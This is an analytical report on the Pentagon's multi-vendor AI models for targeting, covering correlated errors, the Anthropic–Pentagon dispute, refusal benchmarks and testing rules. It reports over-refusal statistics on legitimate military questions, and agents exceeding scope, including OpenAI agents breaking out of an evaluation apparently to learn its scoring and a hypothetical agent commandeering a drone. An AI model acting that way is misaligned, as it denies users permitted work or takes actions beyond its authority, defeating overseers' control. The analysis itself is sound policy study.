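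There may also be fewer people to notice a change. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is an average of about 14 seconds per strike. A planner working that fast would probably notice if the tool stopped working, but might well miss a shift in what it classifies as a threat.

The Pentagon has begun to look at who should manage models from several vendors. In late October, Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. Its recommendations must cover "AI model management", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

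### Trust carried from one model to the next

Operators learn where a tool tends to fail, and much of that knowledge no longer applies when the model changes. An officer may have worked for months with a model that always warned about old records. If its replacement gives no such warnings, the officer could assume that the file is current. Some staff at CENTCOM reportedly made a similar assumption about Maven before the Minab strike. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound warning from ChatGPT because Grok gave them one bad answer.

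Michael's evidence for the new models is that users like one of them and find another fast. Neither measures accuracy, which varies a good deal between models. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models answered from memory and newer ones have since replaced them, so the rates don't apply to Maven. Still, where rates vary this much, a habit of checking one answer in ten might suit one model and be reckless with another.

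People also bring expectations from the AI tools they use at home. One US official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription. The Pentagon promotes the military version of ChatGPT as a familiar commercial experience, which should make it easier to learn. That familiarity may also lead people to assume that the version at work has the same strengths, tools and up-to-date information as the one on their phone.

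### Allies with different answers

NATO allies use Maven, and some US allies share intelligence with Washington through it. Release rules limit what each partner receives, so an allied headquarters may ask the same model the same question and get a different answer. Suppose the American staff's model receives ten records about a vehicle, including three intercepts that the ally isn't allowed to see. The American model classifies the vehicle as a threat, but the allied one doesn't. The Americans can't explain the difference without revealing the intercepts, and the allies may conclude that the American model is too aggressive.

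False agreement is the more dangerous outcome. For example, an American model might summarise a report, and the staff might send the summary to an ally. The ally's model then works it into a national assessment, which comes back through Maven. An American staff could now count one source as two, a mistake intelligence officers call circular reporting. People made this mistake long before AI, but models reword everything they pass on, which makes the common origin harder to recognise. No published case shows this happening through Maven.

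### Asking until a model says yes

Relying on models from several vendors becomes risky when an operator chooses among them after seeing their answers. Choosing a model beforehand for its strengths is sensible. Michael has said that Claude is good at coding and that xAI's models have an advantage with real-time content.

An officer who already believes a vehicle is hostile can keep asking different models until one agrees. Suppose each model wrongly calls a harmless vehicle a threat 10 percent of the time, and the models' errors are independent. When the vehicle is harmless, the officer will still get support in 19 percent of cases with two models and 27 percent with three. If the log keeps only the last answer, a reviewer will see that the officer consulted a model and followed its advice, but not whether other models disagreed first.

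An operator under time pressure may see the first answer as a glitch, especially if it is a refusal, and try another model without any bad intent. When vendors' limits differ, requests will tend to move towards the vendor with the fewest.

### The case for variety

The strongest argument for using several vendors is the removal of Claude. The order came on 27 February, and the Pentagon announced its completion on 5 October, over seven months later and past its own six-month deadline. For much of that time, the Pentagon was fighting a war with help from a vendor it was trying to exclude. It could have switched much sooner if it had already integrated and tested a second model. Michael adds that relying on one model was a mistake even without a dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. An outage or a newly discovered security flaw would also require an alternative.

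Using models from several vendors doesn't protect against a fault in the platform they share. If Maven retrieves an outdated record, it can give that record to every vendor's model.

The other argument for variety is that a second model can check the first. This helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The table covers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each model wrong on 100 of them.

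| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the questions, and the second model exposes 90 of the first model's 100 errors. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, so both are wrong on 5.5 percent of the questions and the second model exposes only 45 errors. The correlated pair also agrees more often, on 910 questions instead of 820, so it looks more reassuring even though it catches fewer errors.

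Errors by two vendors' models can have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the models are dissimilar. If half of each model's errors come from faulty records that both models read, and the other half are independent, the correlation would be 0.47. A figure of 0.5 is therefore plausible for tools that draw on one database, though nobody has published a measurement.

### How correlated are real models' errors?

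Outside the military, researchers have found that different models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another set, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

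Neither figure can replace the 0.5 in the calculation, because both measure how often two wrong answers match, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. A third test came closer to providing a substitute. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues correlated the models' differences from a human's ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Using that value would put the error rate among agreed answers at about 7 percent. This may overstate the problem, because any mistake in the human rating would appear as the same error in both models.

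In this study, using models from different vendors did little to make their errors independent. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the rate rose by nearly 14 points. A force that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore end up with models that tend to make the same mistakes.

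More recent results are mostly similar. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested models on difficult graduate-level questions with four options. In an exploratory comparison, GPT and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. The pattern was not clear for Claude Opus 4.7, the largest Claude model compared, which fits poorly with the idea that better models share more errors. The comparison was too small to be conclusive.

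Ding also shows why asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for a second opinion. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The questions were very hard and GPT-4.1 is an old model, but its consistency was little indication of whether it was right.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closest to the two-headquarters problem because its models applied written standards to text. Language models and specialised grading models made correlated errors, and still did so when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model. The AI judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Unstated conventions are one possible cause, but the data can't separate them from others, such as similar training. If the same happens with "likely threat", models A and B could agree while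 both use the term differently from the commander.

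## Whose limits should the model follow?

When one model refuses a request and an officer takes it to another that accepts, the officer is also choosing whose rules apply. At least four sets of limits can apply: the principles the vendor trained into the model, the commander's intent, military orders and the law of war. They usually agree. When they conflict, an officer with 40 minutes to protect a port has no time to negotiate with the vendor, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

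Alignment is AI researchers' term for making a model do what people want, but here those people want different things. Suppose a launcher at site E is parked beside a clinic, only one source has identified it, and the officer asks a model to draft the strike order.

| Source of the limit | In the port example | Who can change it, and roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's principles | Refuse, or write something vague, because people at the clinic could die | The vendor, by training a new model over weeks or months |
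| Commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose) | Keep the port open | The commander, at once |
| Military orders | Wait for a second source before any strike | A higher headquarters, in minutes to days |
| Law of war | Weigh the expected harm at the clinic against the military advantage | States, over years |

A commander can clarify the intent, a higher headquarters can waive an order and a lawyer can interpret the law, all within the 40 minutes, but nobody at the port can change how the vendor trained the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much say a vendor should have.

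### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and its facts are mostly undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff were already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not see these exclusions as a security risk at the time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

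That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every contract for AI services, requiring an "any lawful use" clause in his AI strategy memorandum, which also calls for adopting new models within 30 days.

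An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the raid that captured Maduro. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

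Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and said that if Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

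Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, who had led the talks for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

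### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
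| Ruling | The designation was unlawful | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

The Pentagon's written case in California was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to the model once the Pentagon is running it. The judge also noted that the government was discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

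The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that somebody may manipulate how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that they don't matter under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

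Every large vendor trains its models to refuse some things, so the Pentagon could plausibly use the majority's reasoning against any of them, not only Anthropic. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that vendors will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

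The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Each ruling applies only to its own statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the California injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts under FASCSA.

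### What the other vendors accepted

OpenAI says its exclusions largely match the two that the Pentagon rejected, but Google reportedly accepted any lawful use. SpaceX, which supplies the Grok models, probably did too, since the January memorandum requires a clause allowing any lawful use in every AI contract.

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may lie in contract wording. A contract can ban autonomous weapons outright, or only where law or Pentagon policy already does. Both versions exclude the same uses when signed, but if the Pentagon later relaxes its policy, only the second will exclude fewer. A contract also has to specify who decides whether a particular use is excluded, which press summaries rarely cover.

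Amodei gave a less charitable explanation in an internal memo that leaked in March. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. He was writing about a competitor, hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

### Is the vendor right about its own model?

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows things about Claude that a customer can't easily see. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models fail, not from second-guessing the department on military operations. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake.

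Published tests support the general claim. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, Claude sometimes broke legal limits and planned much worse when reports conflicted. No model controlled a weapon in those tests, but there is little reason to expect one to do better in that role, with less time and nobody reading its output.

Reliability is an odd basis for a fixed exclusion, though, because models improve. If reliability is the real reason, Anthropic should be able to name the level of accuracy at which it would end the exclusion. The company has also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and higher accuracy would not resolve that objection.

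The exclusion may also be too narrow. It forbids a model to select and attack targets alone, but allows one to rank targets for an officer who spends a minute on each. The evidence on automation bias suggests that such an officer may not check much. A model too unreliable to select and attack targets alone is only somewhat safer when it ranks them for this officer, and the military was using Claude for that or something close to it.

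Anthropic argues that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. An analyst could always read one person's public posts, but a model can read and link everybody's, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law. That description seems right, but it is less clear that a vendor should fix the problem. Anthropic's surveillance exclusion binds only people who use Claude, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. If rivals will sell the same capability without the exclusion, only Congress can protect the public for long.

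### Should an elected government accept a supplier's limits?

The Pentagon's argument begins with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but voters did not elect Anthropic. People who sympathise with Anthropic's two exclusions might object if a vendor with other politics refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds the practical point that commanders can't be sure what they can count on if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

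Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The California judge also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. The remaining dispute is over whether a company may sell a model for most military uses while withholding it for a few, and what the government may do to a company that tries.

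"Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons. Whenever it relaxes those rules, it can use the model in more ways, and the vendor has no say.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two exclusions would have barely restricted it at the time. Its stronger objection concerns borderline cases. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide, and a commander with so little time could not stop to call Anthropic. This is a good argument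 against deciding exceptions by phone, but it would not apply to exceptions that the two sides write down in advance.

The Pentagon also argues that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California court describes what looks like the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which rejected some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists further refusals from the appeal record, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. None of these accounts describes a refusal during combat.

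The fear is still sensible. If a model refuses to write a strike order, an officer can write it by hand, so the refusal only delays the work. But a staff that has given up its older tools may be slow without the model, and in the port example a launcher could fire during the delay. A refusal could also save lives if the site next to the launcher really is a clinic and the officer has overlooked it. How often each outcome occurs depends on what the vendor trained the model to do, which a contract doesn't change.

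### Removing a clause does not remove a refusal

The California court distinguishes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes how the model responds, monitoring software looks for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and the customer promises to follow a usage policy.

Claude Gov has a weaker version of the second layer. It records risk scores but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The third layer has no technical force. Anthropic doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't switch off or alter a model after delivery. An officer who used Claude Gov for an excluded purpose would have broken the contract, but the contract would not have made the model refuse.

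If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use" on 27 February, the Pentagon would still have had the same Claude on 28 February, with the same tendency to refuse some questions and answer others vaguely. The agreement would not have helped a commander worried about refusals until Anthropic trained a new model.

The D.C. Circuit's majority based its ruling on training, but training is a weak reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, and some competing models refuse more.

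### How often do models refuse military questions?

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 legitimate questions of the kind soldiers often ask. The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much.

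| Public version of the model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

In the few remaining cases, the model responded that it lacked the information. A deflection is a generic answer or a change of subject. The blank responses probably come from filtering software around the model, and a vendor could remove that software fairly easily for a military customer.

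OpenAI stayed on the Pentagon's networks, yet GPT-5.2 refused about twice as often as the larger Claude model. A vendor's contract is therefore a poor guide to how its model will respond. But these are the public versions, and the ones on classified networks may refuse much less. The CDC's trouble with the commercial model suggests that Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to reduce refusals.

Refusal rates depend on a model's settings as well as its vendor. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 percent of the questions when it answered directly and 83 percent when it reasoned first. A unit that turns on reasoning to get more careful answers could therefore have more of its questions refused.

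*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, found far fewer refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of the questions in that test, compared with 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions but scored 94.3 percent for accuracy on *ARMOR 2025*, so it can't have refused many there.

The two results are compatible if sensitive questions are rare. Suppose a staff asks 500 questions a day and ten of them resemble the veterans' set. A model that refuses 95 percent of those ten and answers everything else would refuse only about 2 percent of all questions, but the refusals would fall on the questions closest to the fighting. *ARMOR 2025* found its few refusals concentrated on similar questions, such as when soldiers may open fire and how to treat detainees.

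Softened answers are harder to count than refusals and probably more dangerous. An officer who gets a refusal knows to ask somebody else, but may not notice that a tactful paragraph about site E is incomplete. FitzGerald and colleagues used software that first searched each response for phrases like "I can't", and a second model classified only the responses that contained one. Vague responses without such a phrase counted as answers, so the deflection rates are probably too low.

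### What it costs to make a model refuse less

Training a model on military material doesn't necessarily make it more willing to answer. EdgeRunner adapted gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's freely available models, for military work. The original refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions, and the adapted version refused 96.7 percent.

FitzGerald and colleagues then altered the adapted model directly to suppress refusals. They produced versions altered to different degrees and tested each on military tasks such as combat medicine, logistics and aircraft maintenance. The table shows three of these versions, and its last two columns show how far scores fell relative to the unaltered model.

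| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks, average | Test of popular misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0% | | |
| Lightly altered | 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| More heavily altered | 88.2% | −7.1% | −15.8% |
| Highest answer rate | 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

After the first step, the model answers 23 times as many of the questions, and its average score on military tasks falls by 2 percent. That average doesn't capture all the damage, because the model's score on questions about popular misconceptions has already fallen by 13 percent. At the highest answer rate, its score on one set of combat medicine questions falls by 12 percent.

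The researchers looked at cases that the original model had got right and a heavily altered one got wrong. The altered model's reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes. For an operator, such a mistake can be worse than a refusal. A refusal is obvious and delays the operator by a few minutes, but an operator may not notice a wrong dose in an answer that sounds confident.

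The test also can't show whether an altered model would help with an unlawful request, because every question in it was legitimate. Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. If a model never refuses anything, that duty falls entirely on the people working with it, who may have little time to decide.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the military needs models built for it from the start, without the training examples that cause these refusals. They would remove only the behaviour that stops soldiers from doing their mission and keep other safety behaviour. This aim is sensible and would address the Pentagon's complaint better than a contract clause does. But they don't test such a model, and a small company's 20-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of what a frontier model would lose under the same approach. Someone would also have to decide which refusals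 to keep.

### Staying within authorised scope

Like a model that only writes, a model that acts through tools can fail its user by doing too little, but it can also do too much. It may search databases, send messages or assign a drone, and the California court notes that a model is more likely to behave in ways its developers did not intend when it does such things with little supervision.

Suppose the officer tells an agent to find out whether site B is a decoy. The nearest drone is watching the southern road for another unit. The agent redirects it, gets a clear picture of the decoy and reports back in six minutes. The agent has followed the officer's instruction, served the commander's intent and broken no law, but it has taken a drone the officer had no authority to move, and the other unit can no longer see what is coming up the road.

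"Any lawful use" settles what the Pentagon may use a model for, but not what the model may do while carrying out a task. Authorised scope has to specify which data the model may read, which systems it may change, and when it must stop and ask.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that frontier models can exceed their scope without being told to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). None of these incidents happened in a military operation, but in each case the agents had been given a legitimate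 job and went outside its limits to get it done.

Access controls are the obvious protection, since an agent can't redirect a drone it isn't connected to. But the Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated too, so access controls alone are not enough. The model also has to treat a boundary as part of the task, even when crossing it would produce a better answer. This can conflict with the effort to reduce refusals. An agent that stops to ask whenever its authority is unclear will sometimes stop at a bad moment, and an officer in a hurry may see that as another refusal.

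OpenAI judged that one of its own models did not meet this standard. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was also a vendor's limit, and it was stricter than Anthropic's two exclusions because it withheld the model from everyone for every purpose. A lawful-use clause does not entitle the Pentagon to a model that the vendor decides not to release.

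## What tests and working rules would justify relying on a model?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. A military headquarters needs different tests, because a vendor can't know which records the staff will search, how old those records are, or how many minutes an officer has to read the answer. Law and policy already require some checking before an attack but leave most of the detail to commanders.

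### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, sets out what an attacker must do before an attack. A presentation from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides these duties into seven parts, beginning with taking constant care to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and taking feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though its law of war manual also calls for feasible precautions.

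The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on the attack, whether the target came from an informant, a map or a model. Article 57 doesn't require a person to do every check by eye, so software could do some of the checking. But a staff that counts a model's recommendation as verification should know how often such recommendations are right.

How much checking is "feasible" is open to dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists factors that can affect this, including how urgently the target must be destroyed, how close civilians are and how much risk a precaution adds for the attacker's own troops. A launcher that is about to fire leaves less time for checking than a building that has stood in the same place for years.

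Faster tools could therefore make the duty more demanding. If a model saves a staff 20 minutes, they can make checks that used to be impractical. A commander whose software can open a current map in five seconds will struggle to argue that there was no time to check it.

### Which rules cover a model that only advises?

| Rule | Does it cover advice from a model? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
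| Article 57 | Yes, because it binds those who plan the attack | In force for the treaty's parties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not clearly | The 2023 version has an update due; no new text appears to be public |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes, through training | Not legally binding; nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024 |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Probably, at least for some systems | Stalled in the Senate |

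The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on weapon systems doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover targeting software. Software can select and engage targets without an operator, just as a drone can, but people still tend to apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone rather than to the software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

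Under CSIS's definition, a system in which a model ranks targets and an officer approves the first one isn't autonomous, because a person has intervened, even if the approval took two seconds. Rules for decision support therefore have to cover the quality of the approval as well as whether it happened.

The Political Declaration comes closer to this. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision calling on states to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That includes an officer who only reads summaries. But the provision doesn't say how much training is enough, so a state could claim that a half-hour course complies.

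NDTV reports that the unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026 also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same reporting (*Bloomberg*) adds that the doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control.

### Fewer testers, more to test

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By September, staffing had recovered to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog.

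The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, which is more worrying for AI because the Pentagon wants to field it quickly. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it identified no case of this happening.

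Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because by August 2026 it had put its public reports behind a login for Pentagon staff, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold details of a flaw, but not to keep Congress and the public from learning whether a system passed.

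The Pentagon has also made it easier to skip tests. Kane and Chaudhry write that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by statute. One of the June memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, but the memorandum assigns no office or funding to it.

The Senate's draft defence bill would reverse part of this. According to Arms Control Today, it would require DOT&E to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The systems would have to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. But the administration's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, so Congress would also have to fund the work. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

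The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to begin debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish work on them by 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI text is largely based, and he is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee after the Democrats' victory in November. The text could therefore return even if the current Senate bill expires.

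### Eight requirements

A headquarters can set its own conditions for relying on a model without waiting for Congress. The eight below are based on failures already found in tests and wartime reports.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Tests on the unit's own task, at the speed of real operations | A good public score that doesn't carry over to local data or hurried staff |
| Error rates for each type of case | An average that hides poor results on rare or dangerous cases |
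| Confidence figures checked against known answers | "Almost certainly" attached to answers that are often wrong |
| Dated sources that open in seconds | Invented facts and old records |
| Permission to answer "not enough information" | A confident choice between conflicting reports |
| A fixed model version, with a new test after any change | A change in advice that looks like a change in the enemy |
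| Logs of the whole exchange | An investigation that finds only the question and the final answer |
| A practised way of working without the model | Outages, refusals and staff who have lost the skill |

The first test should measure the staff and the model together. In the port example, the headquarters could take old cases with known answers and give half to officers with the model and half to officers without it, with the same few minutes for each case. Some files would include an outdated record, a decoy or a crucial report that the search tool tends to miss. The organisers would count how many false targets each group approved and how many real ones it rejected. The headquarters could then see whether the officers with the model were faster but approved more false targets, and how many more.

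**Types of case.** Suppose a tool is right in 98 percent of 900 desert cases and 68 percent of 100 urban ones, or 95 percent overall. If a unit using it then moves to an area where half the cases are urban, its accuracy falls to 83 percent even though the tool hasn't changed. Mistakes in urban cases are also the most likely to kill civilians.

To check a model's stated confidence of 90 percent, testers collect many answers with that label and count how many are right. If only 70 percent are, the screen should show 70 or no figure. Image classifiers need the same check. Combat records are a poor way to judge which answers were right, because they can list a burning decoy as a destroyed launcher.

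Each source link should open the exact passage and show its date. An operator can't tell from links alone whether something was left out, so the screen should also show how many relevant records the search found and how many the model received. Seeing that the model had received 10 of 40 records would have given the port officer a reason to look for the report of decoys.

A test can discourage guessing through its scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and "not enough information" scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering raises the average score only when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is above zero, or *p* is above 80 percent. With a penalty of 19 points, the threshold rises to 95 percent. A commander could use different penalties to set different standards for a summary and a strike. Testers would also have to count how often the tool declines to answer,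 because a tool that always declines makes no mistakes but is useless.

A new version of a model can have the same score as the old one and still fail on different cases. Suppose each version gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, but only ten of those cases are the same. The new version fails on 40 cases that the old one got right, so a matching score isn't enough to justify relying on it. New instructions, search settings or compression can also change the output, so the model needs another test after any of these changes.

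**Logs.** A Pentagon rule in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write software to treat the code as unverified, record the models and versions they used, and have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No equivalent public rule appears to cover an officer who uses a model to rank targets. A log for that use should record the model and version, as well as its standing instructions, the records it received, answers from any other models, and the officer's reasons for rejecting advice.

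A written plan for working without the model is of little use if nobody has practised it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that cutting people and time from decisions could leave a force less resilient when the software fails. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. A headquarters could assess its own staff sooner by switching the model off during exercises and measuring how long the same work takes.

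### How many cases are enough?

If a tool gets 300 representative cases right in a row, its true error rate is very probably below 1 percent. A tool with a 1 percent error rate would do this only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

Showing that an error rate is lower takes a larger test. A fivefold speed-up could require a rate below 0.4 percent, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 750 cases without a mistake. Even one mistake would leave the claim unproven.

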